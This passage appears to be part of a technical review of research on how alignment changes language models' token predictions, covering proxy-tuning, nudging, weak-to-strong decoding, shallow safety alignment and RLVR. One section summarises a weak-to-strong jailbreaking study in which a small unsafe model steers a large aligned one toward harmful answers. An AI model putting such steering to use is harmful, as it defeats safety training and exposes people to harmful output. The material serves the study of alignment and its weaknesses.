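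The formula can also transfer facts. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on news articles relevant to a set of multiple-choice questions, then applied the resulting difference to GPT-3.5, whose training data ended earlier. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2 to 56.5 percent. The gain is small, but it means successful transfer doesn't prove that a difference is stylistic.

Code training transferred much less well. With a 7B code model supplying the difference, Llama-2 70B solved 70.7 percent of a set of Python problems within ten attempts. The small code model solved 68.9 percent by itself, and a 70B model trained on code solved 89.2 percent.

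Reasoning is an intermediate case. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) steered Qwen2.5-32B with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to write long chains of reasoning. This raised the large model's average score on six tests of maths, science and coding from 35.0 to 42.5 percent. That gain was 45 percent of the gain from training a 32B model directly on 1,000 reasoning examples, but only 30 percent of the gain from training one on 800,000.

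Chen and colleagues ran into a different limit when they tried to move their "superficial knowledge" between Llama-2 7B and 13B. They couldn't move the new output layer itself, because it depends on the numbers that one network computes. They could move changes to token scores, but not all equally well. Including more low-ranked tokens captures more detail, but those tokens follow different patterns in different models.

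### Inserting a few words

If alignment changes few tokens, it might be enough to steer only at those positions, but they have to be found without an aligned version of the large model. *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) uses the base model's uncertainty to find them. The large base model writes by greedy decoding until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. A small aligned model then writes one word, and the base model continues. If the small model would finish the answer within 16 tokens at that point, the system uses its ending instead.

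The method inserts whole words rather than single tokens because single tokens could be extended into different words. On maths problems, the small Llama-2 model usually began with "Sure", which the base model extended to "Surely", and the answer that followed was usually worse.

Uncertainty predicted disagreement rather well. Fei and colleagues call a position alignment-related if its base rank is above 3, which is also the definition of a shifted position. Over 80 percent of these positions fell below a threshold of 0.5, compared with only 11 percent of all positions. Many of that 11 percent were probably false alarms. If 6 percent of all positions were shifted, in line with Lin and colleagues' figures, 80 percent of those would be 4.8 percent of all positions, which is less than half of the 11 percent.

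It is also unclear how much this has to do with alignment. When the base model gave its first choice a probability below 0.1, that choice differed from the aligned model's first choice over 90 percent of the time. But a well-calibrated model should be wrong that often on any text when it is that unsure. Text from an unrelated model would again be a useful baseline.

The small aligned model also has to suggest roughly what the large one would have written. At the alignment-related positions, the large aligned model's first choice was among the small one's top three this often:

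| Task | Llama-2 | Gemma-2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 82.6% | 87.6% | 38.0% |
| General knowledge | 65.4% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| Open-ended instructions | 69.7% | 59.6% | 46.9% |

So the difference transfers between sizes fairly well in two families and poorly in the third. Even so, nudging worked in all three. The average scores on 11 tests of reasoning and knowledge were:

| Large and small model | Large base | Small aligned | Nudged | Large aligned |
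|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 70B and 7B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2, 27B and 2B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo, 7B and 1B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

The small model typically supplied about 10 percent of the tokens, but only about 5 percent for Gemma-2. These were mostly formatting and transitions. Using a larger version of the small model hardly helped, while using a larger base model helped a great deal.

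Comparing against the base scores exaggerates how much the inserted words contributed. Fei and colleagues gave the models no examples, and Gemma-2 27B's score on grade-school maths rose from 6.7 to 74.6 percent with nudging. *Well Begun is Half Done* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same base model scores 82.6 percent with four worked examples in the prompt. The model could evidently do the maths already, and the inserted words helped it start solving the problem and stop at the end.

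Nudging also beat proxy-tuning by 5 to 10 points on smaller samples of the same tests. The comparison is imperfect because the proxy-tuning here used only tokens that appeared in the top 100 of all three models.

The method largely failed with Llama-3. Combining the 70B base model with the 8B aligned model did worse on many tests than using the 8B model alone. Fei and colleagues point to Meta's more extensive training for maths, coding and reasoning. Meta's figures support this, since the 8B aligned model scored 51.9 percent on a set of harder maths problems, while the 70B base model scored 41.4 percent even when given examples. URIAL's three-example prompt also fell behind with this generation of models. Newer alignment training seems to add abilities that a few changed words can't supply.

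### Who wrote the other 90 percent?

The experiments show that much of the difference between base and aligned models can be transferred from a small model to a large one. When a small model inserts 10 percent of the tokens and the result scores as well as a large aligned model, it doesn't follow that alignment would have left the base model's other 90 percent unchanged. Fei and colleagues come close to drawing that conclusion when they suggest that alignment "only requires modifying models' behavior on a small subset of tokens".

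The large base model did write those tokens, but after a prefix that included the inserted words. In one example, an apple is cut into 8 pieces, and the model has to work out how many three siblings ate. Llama-2 70B alone answered 3. With nudging, the answer began with a line about working step by step, then went through each sibling's share and reached the correct total of 6. Even if the base model chose every digit of that calculation, it didn't do the calculation without nudging.

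Models with similar scores can also give different answers. One of the 11 tests asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or haven't flipped it. The large aligned Llama-2 model scored 38.3 percent, often because it said the chance was 50 percent, while the nudged model scored 57.4 percent. Alignment had given the large model a habit that nudging didn't fully reproduce. This difference raised the nudged model's score, but it weakens the claim that the nudged model shows what alignment leaves unchanged.

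With proxy-tuning, even the question of which model wrote a token has no clear answer. The same formula can be written as

$$\tilde p(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p_S(v)\,\frac{q_L(v)}{q_S(v)}$$

which describes a small aligned model corrected by the difference between a large and a small base model. Mitchell and colleagues found that this correction, too, was small at most tokens and large at a few. In an answer about the calories in cauliflower, one large correction fell on the number of calories. At a position where all three models agree, the output is equally the large base model's and the small aligned model's.

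Liu and colleagues compared the steered model's probabilities with the large base model's, and Mitchell and colleagues compared them with the small aligned model's. Neither comparison can show whether aligning the large model directly would have changed its predictions at positions where the small base and aligned models agreed, because that requires the large aligned model.

### Writing only the opening

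In weak-to-strong decoding, Song and colleagues have a small aligned model begin the answer and a large base model finish it. They had noticed that large base models assign only moderate probability to good openings, but predict the rest of a good answer much more easily once the opening is in place.

Their small model, Pilot-3B, is a 3B Llama model with extra preference training. It drafts an answer, and the large base model reads the draft. The base model takes over at the first point where the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to six consecutive tokens reaches 0.8:

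$$\Big(\prod_{j=i-5}^{i} q_L(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})\Big)^{1/6} \ge 0.8$$

Results for two of their base models, with URIAL for comparison on open-ended instructions:

| Test | Llama-3.1 70B base | With Pilot-3B | Gemma-2 27B base | With Pilot-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate adjusted for length | 2.5% | 23.7% | 3.3% | 23.3% |
| Same test with URIAL | 9.8% | | 9.0% | |
| Grade-school maths, correct | 82.3% | 82.5% | 82.6% | 85.5% |
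| Python problems, solved | 51.8% | 53.1% | 62.8% | 65.9% |

The gains on open-ended instructions are large, but they are weak evidence that a few opening tokens are enough for ordinary questions, because the "opening" could be long. Pilot-3B could write up to 512 tokens, which was also the limit for whole answers on three of the five preference benchmarks, so it could have written entire answers on those three. In a sample of 100 answers to AlpacaEval 2, 57 percent of the handovers came after the detailed part of the answer had begun. Stricter thresholds, which leave more of the writing to Pilot-3B, raised the score on this test.

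Handovers came much earlier in maths, and the base model's ability largely determined the score. Pilot-3B scored 77.3 percent by itself and Gemma-2 2B scored 33.6 percent. When Pilot-3B started the answers and Gemma-2 2B finished them, the score was 39.1 percent, so a short opening from the better model gave the weaker one little of its ability.

### Steering at uncertain positions

Opening tokens aren't necessarily the best place to intervene. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* tests several ways of choosing positions, using a value model in place of a small aligned model. The value model predicts from an unfinished answer how good the finished one will be. At the selected positions, the method multiplies the base probability of each of the most likely tokens by $e^{\beta V}$, where $V$ is the predicted value after adding that token and $\beta$ sets the strength of the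 adjustment. Everywhere else, it leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged.

The study compared four ways of choosing which positions to steer: at random, from the start of the answer, by the network's attention patterns, and by entropy. Entropy worked best on both safety and helpfulness. Choosing early positions was competitive on harmful requests when the method steered only a few tokens, which fits shallow safety alignment, but the benefit soon levelled off. On ordinary instructions, steering more of the early tokens made the answers worse, so the opening seems to matter more for refusing than for answering well.

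The best results usually came from steering between 20 and 80 percent of tokens. With 20 to 40 percent steered, Qwen3 base models matched their aligned versions on most of the tests, while Llama-3 base models matched theirs only on safety. Even 20 percent is far more than the 5 to 8 percent of shifted tokens that Lin and colleagues counted. High entropy is also an imperfect guide to which tokens matter, as the paper acknowledges, because it picks out some that make no difference and misses some that greatly affect what comes later.

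Value models of 3 or 4 billion parameters could also guide base models of 8 to 14 billion, often with even fewer steered positions. This shows that a small model's evaluation of answers can transfer to a larger model, which is different from transferring an alignment difference. The scores need some caution because the reward model used to score the answers is from the same series as the one used to train the value models. GPT-4o evaluations of some of the settings showed the same relative trends.

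### Safe and unsafe models

A small unaligned model could also steer a large aligned one into harmful answers. *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) measures how safe and unsafe Llama-2 models differ along the same text. An unsafe 7B model wrote responses of up to 256 tokens, and the study calculated its KL divergence from safe 7B and 13B models at each position, averaged over 500 samples. The divergence was high over the first few tokens and then fell. The models' ten most probable tokens overlapped by 50 percent at the start and by more than 60 percent later.

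This agrees with what Qi and colleagues found along harmful answers. The overlap is weaker evidence than the KL curve, because a safe model could have a harmful continuation among its top ten and still almost never produce it. The fall in KL is more interesting because it occurred along the unsafe model's answers, whereas Lin and colleagues saw the gap narrow along the aligned model's answers.

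## Why does the difference fade along the response?

In most of the profiles so far, the aligned and base models differ most at the start of a response and less later on. There are three main explanations for this, and each gives a different condition under which the late difference should stay large:

| Explanation | The late difference should stay large if |
|---|---|
| Training puts little pressure on late positions | training rewards or penalises choices made late in the response |
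| The earlier text tells the base model what kind of response this is | the earlier text is a poor guide to what the aligned model writes next |
| Late tokens are nearly forced, so any two competent models agree | the late text leaves many good continuations open |

An informative prefix can lead two models to similar predictions without forcing the next token. After "My favorite city is", both may give similar probabilities to the same fifty cities, but in the kickball answer the prefix nearly forced "ball". More than one of these explanations can be true, and one can cause another. For example, if the base model already predicts the late tokens well, training has little to correct there.

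### Pressure where harm is decided

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives the most precise argument that training puts little pressure on late positions. It concerns training that minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[H(y)] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \parallel q)$$

where $H(y)$ is a harm score between 0 and 1 for the whole response $y$, $p_\theta$ is the model in training, $q$ is the base model, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily harm counts. This is reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model, with harm as a negative reward.

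The argument follows the expected harm as the response grows. Let $h_t$ be the average harm score over all the ways the model might finish the response after its first $t$ tokens. Each new token can raise or lower this expectation, but on average it leaves it where it was:

$$\mathbb{E}[h_t \mid y_{<t}] = h_{t-1}$$

A quantity with this property is a martingale. It has the property because $h_{t-1}$ is already an average over every token that could come next. Young then defines the harm information at position $t$ as the average squared change in expected harm:

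$$I_t = \mathbb{E}\big[(h_t - h_{t-1})^2\big]$$

Changes at different positions are uncorrelated, so the $I_t$ add up to the total variance of the harm score.

A standard identity in reinforcement learning gives the gradient of expected harm, which is the direction in which training pushes the model's weights:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[H] = \mathbb{E}\big[H(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\big]$$

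Both factors on the right split into one term per position. $H(y)$ is the initial expectation $h_0$ plus all the later changes in $h$, and the log-probability is a sum over tokens. When Young multiplies them out, every product of terms from two different positions averages to zero. A change in expected harm before position $t$ is already fixed when the model picks token $t$, and a change after it averages to zero whatever that token was. This leaves

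$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[H] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The pressure at a position depends on how much the choice of token there changes the expected harm. If the first $k$ tokens determine the harm score, no later token can change $h_t$. Every later term is then zero, because a constant has zero covariance with anything. Young calls the smallest such $k$ the harm horizon.

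Suppose a response has only two tokens. At the first, the model complies with a harmful request with probability 0.3 and refuses otherwise. In one version of this example, a model that has complied always continues to comply at the second token, while in another it switches to refusing half the time.

| | Complying settles harm | Model can turn back |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm at the start | 0.30 | 0.15 |
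| Expected harm after complying | 1 | 0.5 |
| Expected harm after refusing | 0 | 0 |
| Harm information, first token | 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21 | 0.3 × 0.35² + 0.7 × 0.15² = 0.0525 |
| Harm information, second token | 0 | 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.075 |

When the model can turn away from a harmful answer it has started, the second token carries more harm information than the first. A short harm horizon is therefore an assumption about responses that doesn't follow from generating them left to right, and it isn't always a good one. After the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful response less than half the time, so those tokens didn't determine whether the response would be harmful.

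### Does KL follow harm information?

Young concludes that the KL divergence between the aligned and base models tracks harm information $I_t$, and that this explains the profile that Qi, Panda and colleagues found for refusals. Young bases this on a theorem that, for small $\lambda$, the KL at position $t$ is at most a constant times $\lambda^2 I_t$.

The claim fits the two-token example well. If the model can adjust each choice separately, the best solution for small $\lambda$ has a KL of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2 I_t$ at each position. But in general the theorem gives only an upper bound, so the KL must be small where harm information is near zero but can also be small where harm information is high.

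Small $\lambda$ means that training barely changes the model, but real safety training changes it a lot, from complying with most harmful requests to refusing nearly all of them. With a change that large, the KL is no longer proportional to the harm information. If $\lambda$ grows in the example until harm disappears, the KL is 0.04 nats at the first token and 0.12 at the second, a ratio of 3, while the ratio of harm information is only 1.4. The KL beyond the horizon remains zero, though, so if complying already determines whether the response is harmful, the KL at the second token is zero however large $\lambda$ gets.

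The theorem also gives each position its own parameters. A real network uses the same weights at every position, so an update that promotes "I cannot" at the first token can also change predictions at the hundredth. Young addresses this in an appendix that allows the late KL to be above zero, but with the change behind it uncorrelated with harm. This lack of correlation is not very informative, because once harm is settled, nothing later can be correlated with it. The appendix does lead to a useful prediction that aligned models should differ from base models late in a harmful answer without being any more likely to abandon it. Testing this with the Llama-2-7B-Chat figures would also require the rate at which the base model abandons harmful answers after the same starts.

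A bigger problem is that the theorem averages over responses that the model in training writes itself, whereas Qi, Panda and colleagues measured KL along harmful answers from another model. The resulting KL values can differ a lot. In the two-token example with very large $\lambda$, the model complies at the first token 18 percent of the time and then always turns back at the second. Its KL at the second token averages 0.12 nats over its own text, but measuring on harmful text, where the first token complies, would give 0.69 nats, nearly six times as much.

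The example also suggests another reason for weak late pressure. Suppose the model starts to comply only 1 percent of the time, and then switches to refusing in half of those cases. The second token's harm information is then 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, a thirtieth of its earlier value. When the model does start to comply, the second token still determines whether the response is harmful, but training on the model's own responses rarely includes such cases. For models that refuse most harmful requests at once, this explanation is probably more realistic than a strict horizon.

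Young proposes adding a penalty for failing to recover after a harmful start. Beyond the horizon, a penalty of strength $\beta$ adds $\beta$ to the log-odds of a token that begins a refusal. If the base model gives such tokens a 1 percent chance, $\beta = 5$ raises it to 60 percent. If the penalty weakens by 2 percent with each position, the chance falls to 2 percent by position 100. The recovery training of Qi, Panda and colleagues uses the same principle, and it raised the KL late in the response.

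None of this explains why the difference fades in ordinary answers. An early refusal may determine whether a response is harmful, but an ordinary answer that opens well can still turn out unclear, unfriendly or badly organised. The algebra works for any score of a whole response, so the fade would depend on how early in the response that score becomes predictable. The argument also doesn't cover SFT, which was the only alignment training for two of the three pairs that Lin and colleagues compared. SFT trains the model on every token of its example answers, whether or not earlier tokens have already determined the score.

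*ShallowDefend* comes close to a real case of a harm horizon, but the horizon is at the model's decision to comply or refuse, not at the start of the response. In one version of its training, the model earns its reward if that decision matches the known nature of the conversation and some reply follows, whatever the reply says. Young's argument can therefore explain why KL fades after the decision, but an informative prefix would produce the same curve. When the researchers forced a decision to refuse, the reply was safe every time, even before the safety training.

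### Confidence and small gradients

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an account that does cover SFT, along with DPO. It starts from the base model's tendency to continue a response in the direction it has already taken. They assume that after some position $t_c$ in a training response, whether a refusal or a harmful answer, the base model gives each next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is small.

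A model's predictions are hard to change when it is nearly certain of them. If a token has probability $p$, a small increase in its raw score raises its probability at the rate $p(1-p)$. That rate is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Lyu and colleagues prove a similar limit for the whole distribution: after $t_c$, its sensitivity to the scores is below $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. An update therefore hardly changes the late predictions. The model stays nearly certain of them, so the next update hardly changes them either. Lyu and colleagues conclude that training mostly changes the early tokens.

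Lyu and colleagues' measurements don't support the assumption of near-certainty. They ran Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B over the refusals and harmful answers that Qi, Panda and colleagues had collected for 256 harmful requests. The probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. They point out that this is high for open-ended text, where many wordings are acceptable, and present it as evidence for a weaker version of the assumption.

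The base model does become measurably more confident once a response has a direction, but a probability of 0.5 undermines the rest of the argument. The rate $p(1-p)$ is highest at $p = 0.5$, and the limit $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ is 1 at $\epsilon = 0.5$, which is no restriction. In SFT, each example pushes up the score of its next token with a strength of $1-p$. If late tokens have an average probability of 0.5, the average push on them is also 0.5, while the push on an early token can't exceed 1. A late token therefore gets, on average, at least half the push of an early one, and a response has many more late tokens.

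The theorem also applies only when the updates are small in total. Suppose $\epsilon$ starts at 0.01 and we want the theorem to guarantee that late changes stay below 0.1. If early scores are no more sensitive to the weights than late ones, the same limit on the updates keeps any early token's probability from changing by more than about 0.17. That isn't enough to turn a rare refusal opening into the usual one, so the theorem doesn't cover training that makes a base model refuse reliably.

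A better argument for weak late pressure doesn't require the base model to be nearly certain of the next token. Suppose that after a certain prefix, half of the example refusals continue with "help" and half with "assist", and the base model gives each a probability of 0.5. Each example pushes its own word's score up and the other's down, but the pushes cancel over the whole dataset. In general, the average SFT pressure on a token's score after a given prefix is the token's frequency there in the training data minus the model's probability for it. The pressure therefore disappears wherever the base model predicts the right mixture of tokens, even if it is very uncertain which one comes next. On this argument, late pressure is weak because the prefix gives the base model enough information to predict that mixture well.

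*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* proposes instead that early tokens get stronger gradients because they influence every later prediction.

### Preferences that show early

If people can usually tell from the beginning of an answer whether they will prefer it, preference training has a reason to concentrate on early positions, even for ordinary answers. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, tested this by cutting off the ends of answers. They took collections of answer pairs in which one answer is marked as better, kept only the first part of each answer, and trained reward models on what was left. They then measured how often each reward model gave the better answer in a standard test, RewardBench, the higher score:

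| Training data | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

The first half of each answer was about as useful as the whole, and for RLHFlow it was more useful. Language models wrote the answers in the first three collections, and because they write from left to right, this could have put the signal early. The preprint of *Shallow Preference Signals* therefore adds SHP, a collection of answers written by people. Accuracy fell even less there, so the pattern isn't specific to text by language models.

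The results were similar when Qi, Qiu and colleagues used the shortened pairs for DPO. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began with a length-adjusted win rate of 21.5 percent on AlpacaEval 2. Training on full answers raised it to 24.9 percent, and training on the first half of each answer raised it to 25.2 percent. Training on only the first quarter brought no improvement, with a win rate of 21.1 percent.

These results are useful for saving computation, but "early" covers far more tokens here than in a divergence profile. Half of a 300-token answer is 150 tokens, whereas the average base rank in Lin and colleagues' profile was low after a handful. In a separate test on UltraFeedback, reward models trained on the first tenth of each answer were right 70.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 88 percent for full answers. The first tenth of a long answer is longer than a greeting, but it still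 lacked much of the information that full answers gave the reward models.

A signal that is visible early in a response may also be present later. Qi, Qiu and colleagues give the example of two answers to whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger. One starts by saying that 9.9 is bigger and the other that 9.11 is, and both then give reasons. The first few words show which answer is better, but so would the reasons. Training reward models on only the second halves of answers would show whether the signal is concentrated at the start or runs throughout. Young's harm information also leaves out later repetition of a signal, because it counts what a response reveals only where it is first revealed.

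Qi, Qiu and colleagues also measured KL between a DPO-trained Llama-3 model and the SFT model it came from. It was highest at the start, then fell, and stayed below about 0.4 nats throughout. Both models already write like assistants, so the fade doesn't depend on comparing an assistant with a model that might not answer at all. In another experiment, the DPO model wrote the first part of each response and the SFT model wrote the rest. For the same total KL, this got a higher reward than blending the two models' predictions at every token. This suggests that the later part of a good answer depends heavily on a good beginning, as one would expect if the prefix guides how the SFT model continues.

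*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) proposes a form of DPO that gives earlier tokens more weight. If developers train a model this way, any fading in its difference from the base model will partly reflect their choice of weights, so it isn't independent evidence about where in a response preferences lie.

The signal can also be located by token frequency. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) divided answers into common and less common tokens and scored each part with an existing reward model. The less common tokens preserved much more of the difference between good and bad answers, and the resulting ranking agreed with people's choices 61.4 percent of the time. Deleting tokens also makes text shorter and less coherent, as the paper acknowledges, so the exact figure means little. But less common tokens include most names, numbers and technical words,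 which occur throughout an answer, so the result fits poorly with the idea that preferences depend mainly on how an answer opens.

### Text that narrows its own continuation

If the difference fades because later tokens are nearly forced, late text must be more predictable than early text. Yang and colleagues tested this by calculating the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens, for every five tokens of a response. It usually fell along the response in both base and aligned models. It fell even when the prompt was a string of random characters.

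To test why the branching factor falls along the response, the beginning of a model's text was replaced with an equally long block of random tokens, and the model then continued. The branching factor jumped at that point and fell again as the model added its own text. This happened in both base and aligned models, so alignment doesn't cause the decline, although it makes the early fall steeper. Meaningful surprises also raised the branching factor. In a small planning task, it was higher after a message that part of the plan had failed than after a message that everything was going as expected. The increase was smaller in heavily aligned models.

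Yang and colleagues also tried nudging with Llama-3 70B as the base model. The small aligned model supplied words mostly near the beginning of the response, and the branching factor fell after them. A few words from an aligned model can therefore make a base model's later output more predictable without any training.

But two models can both have a low branching factor and still disagree. If both give a token a probability of at least 0.95, their total variation distance is at most 0.05 when it is the same token and at least 0.90 when it is not. Falling uncertainty therefore limits the difference between two models only where they have the same first choice. Yang and colleagues' curves come from each model's own text, so they show that both models become more confident, but not that they favor the same tokens.

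### Which explanations does the evidence separate?

For harmful text, there is strong evidence that weak training pressure matters. Recovery training raised the KL divergence between Llama-2-7B-Chat and its base model at late tokens of harmful answers. Those tokens are therefore not so constrained that two models must agree on them, even with an informative prefix. The original models were close at those positions because training had given them little reason to differ.

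For refusals, the evidence suggests that the difference fades because the prefix is informative. A base model that starts with a refusal phrase usually continues safely, even though it has had no safety training. In this case, the weak training pressure on later tokens looks more like an effect of the models' agreement than its cause.

How predictable the late tokens are depends on who wrote the text. In the refusals and harmful answers that Lyu and colleagues used, the base model gave the actual next token a probability of around 0.5, so the two models could still often disagree. In the aligned model's greedy answers, Lin and colleagues found that this probability rose close to 1. Greedy decoding tends to produce predictable text, so predictable tokens probably account for more of the agreement that Lin and colleagues found than they would in sampled text or text from another model.

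For ordinary answers, nobody has determined whether the difference fades because training puts little pressure on later tokens or because the earlier tokens already help the base model predict them. If the base model predicts the rest of a good answer well, training has little to change. A divergence profile can't separate the two explanations, because both lead to the same falling curve. The experiments on preference data don't settle the question either, because the beginning of a good answer both reveals its quality and guides what comes next.

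## Does the pattern hold for models trained to reason?

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often over thousands of tokens, and developers train them largely by rewarding correct answers. Lin and colleagues found that training changed the assistants of 2023 at few positions, that these were mostly near the start of the response, and that the changes were mostly in style. Any one of these three findings could be false for reasoning models while the other two are true.

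### How many positions change

*Sparse but Critical* compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two RLVR models built on it, SimpleRL and DAPO, each named after its training recipe. The main test was the AIME, an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. The base model solved 8.2 percent of the 2024 problems, SimpleRL 25.5 percent and DAPO 44.8 percent.

Both recipes are forms of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of $G$ responses to the same problem, and a program checks the answers. Each response then gets an advantage, which compares its reward $R_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

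$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and two responses out of eight are right. The right responses then have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the right responses and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones. All tokens in a response share the same advantage, so the reward itself does not limit the change to a few positions.

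Even so, predictions hardly changed at most positions. The researchers ran the base model over text by each RLVR model and found near-zero JS divergence at more than 98 percent of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83 percent for DAPO. DAPO lets a token's probability rise further in a single update and drops the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, which probably explains why the DAPO model changed more. Tests on smaller Qwen models, a Mistral model and graduate-level science questions gave similar results.

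A small share of a long response can still be a lot of tokens. In a 4,000-token response, 17 percent is 680 tokens, about twice the length of a whole Llama-2-Chat answer in Lin and colleagues' study.

The changes were usually small in rank, too. Where JS was above 0.1, the RLVR model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80 percent of the time for DAPO and more than 90 percent for SimpleRL. About 30 percent of the time, it was the base model's top token. If at most 17 percent of DAPO's positions are this divergent, and fewer than a fifth of those have a base rank above 3, then less than about 3.4 percent of all positions are shifted. The same calculation gives about 0.2 percent for SimpleRL. These figures are rough because some shifted tokens may occur where JS is low, but both are below the 5 to 8 percent that Lin and colleagues found.

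*The Imitation Game* counted the classes directly after training models on reasoning problems derived from computer programs:

| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

DeepSeek had already trained one of the study's starting models to reason, so these figures show what further training changed, not the full difference from a pretrained model. SFT ran for about 1,500 updates, while GRPO ran for 190 with a learning rate one-fifth as high and a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. These differences may explain some of the gap in the table. Although GRPO changed the model less, it raised Qwen3-8B's average on general reasoning tests by 3.6 points, compared with 1.5 for SFT.

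*Sparse but Critical* reports the same contrast for Qwen2.5-32B, where SFT changed far more positions than DAPO did. So the extreme sparsity seems to come from RLVR rather than from reasoning itself. A likely reason is that RLVR can promote a token only after the model has sampled it, and there is little to change where the model's usual writing already leads to right answers. SFT also teaches the model someone else's wording habits, which have nothing to do with getting the answer right.

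The base probabilities fit this explanation. At divergent positions, only about 5 percent of DAPO's first choices had a base probability below 0.01, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. RLVR mostly chose among tokens that were already plausible under the base model. The researchers point out that the rare exceptions may still matter, since DAPO has more of them and is the stronger model.

They also followed a 7B model through training, measuring every checkpoint on the final model's text. The highest percentiles of JS grew fastest, so the change became more concentrated over time. The set of divergent positions also became more similar to the final set. This similarity rose sharply near the end, but that rise is less informative because the last checkpoint has to match itself.

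### Where in the response they change

Both RLVR models differed most from the base model near the start of the response, less in the middle and slightly more again at the end. The researchers suggest that the early peak reflects how the model chooses an approach and the late rise reflects how it formats its answer and stops. The late rise makes sense under RLVR, because the model is rewarded only if the checking program finds the right answer in the response. SFT also produced the most divergence near the start, but the divergence stayed raised throughout the response.

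These averages describe individual responses poorly. Large differences appeared sporadically throughout, and the percentile bands around the average were wide. The early peak is also measured in relative position, and the first 1 percent of a 4,000-token response is 40 tokens, which is much longer than a greeting.

A different comparison found that disagreement can grow again as the response gets longer. For *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answer maths and science questions by greedy decoding. They then ran three 1.5-billion-parameter models over its answers: a base model, an ordinary assistant and a reasoning model. At each position, they checked whether each small model's most likely token matched the large model's token.

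When Li and colleagues compared a reasoning model with a base model and with an ordinary assistant, the share of mismatched tokens fell steeply to about 20 percent, then rose and stayed at around 30 percent. They call this a "Global Misalignment Rebound". When they compared an ordinary assistant with a base model, the share fell and stayed low, as Lin and colleagues had found.

The 32B model has about twenty times as many parameters as the small models, so size could account for some of the disagreement. But the small reasoning model is no larger than the other small models, and its disagreement with the 32B model started low and stayed low. Size alone can't explain the rebound, though comparing the 32B model with its own base would be a cleaner test.

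The persistent disagreement may come more from training the models to imitate the writing of R1, DeepSeek's larger model, than from their ability to reason. DeepSeek trained the 32B model by SFT on text from R1, and trained the small reasoning model on similar text. The disagreement therefore fits the finding in *Sparse but Critical* that SFT changes predictions throughout the response.

The rebound could also occur because only longer responses reach the late positions, and a model probably writes longer responses to problems that make it hesitate and check its work. Grouping responses by length and plotting each group separately would show whether disagreement rises within a response.

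#### Disagreement within sentences

Li and colleagues also measured mismatches by token position within each sentence. With the reasoning model, mismatches were most common at the start of a sentence and dropped sharply over the next few tokens, for example from 40 to 15 percent. Mismatches between the ordinary assistant and the base model were spread fairly evenly through the sentence.

So at the start of each sentence in a long chain of reasoning, the model can continue a calculation, question it or try something else, and the text so far may not be enough to predict which. Once a sentence begins with "Wait, let me check", much of the rest is easier to predict. This resembles what happened with refusals when researchers inserted a new assistant turn in the middle of a harmful response. In both cases, the distance from the prompt mattered less than whether the text had reached a point where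 the model could change course.

Li and colleagues used this pattern to reduce computation. The 32B model writes at least the first few tokens of a sentence, and a small model takes over after the two models' first choices have agreed several times in a row. The small model also writes some randomly chosen sentences entirely by itself. The method cut the estimated computation by 30 to 50 percent and kept 86 to 100 percent of the large model's performance. This is good evidence that much of the difference is in sentence openings, although the large model also writes later parts of sentences when the two models continue to disagree.

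### Swapping tokens between the models

A small change in the probabilities could have a large effect or none, so *Sparse but Critical* tests whether the divergent positions account for the gain in accuracy. One model writes the response, but at each position where the JS divergence between the two models, given the text so far, is above a threshold, the other model picks the token. The first model then continues with that token included. The researchers also limited the number of substitutions and measured accuracy as they raised the limit.

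The table gives the number of tokens that actually changed per response, leaving out cases where the two models picked the same token:

| Test and RLVR model | RLVR tokens in base text | Accuracy | Base tokens in RLVR text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
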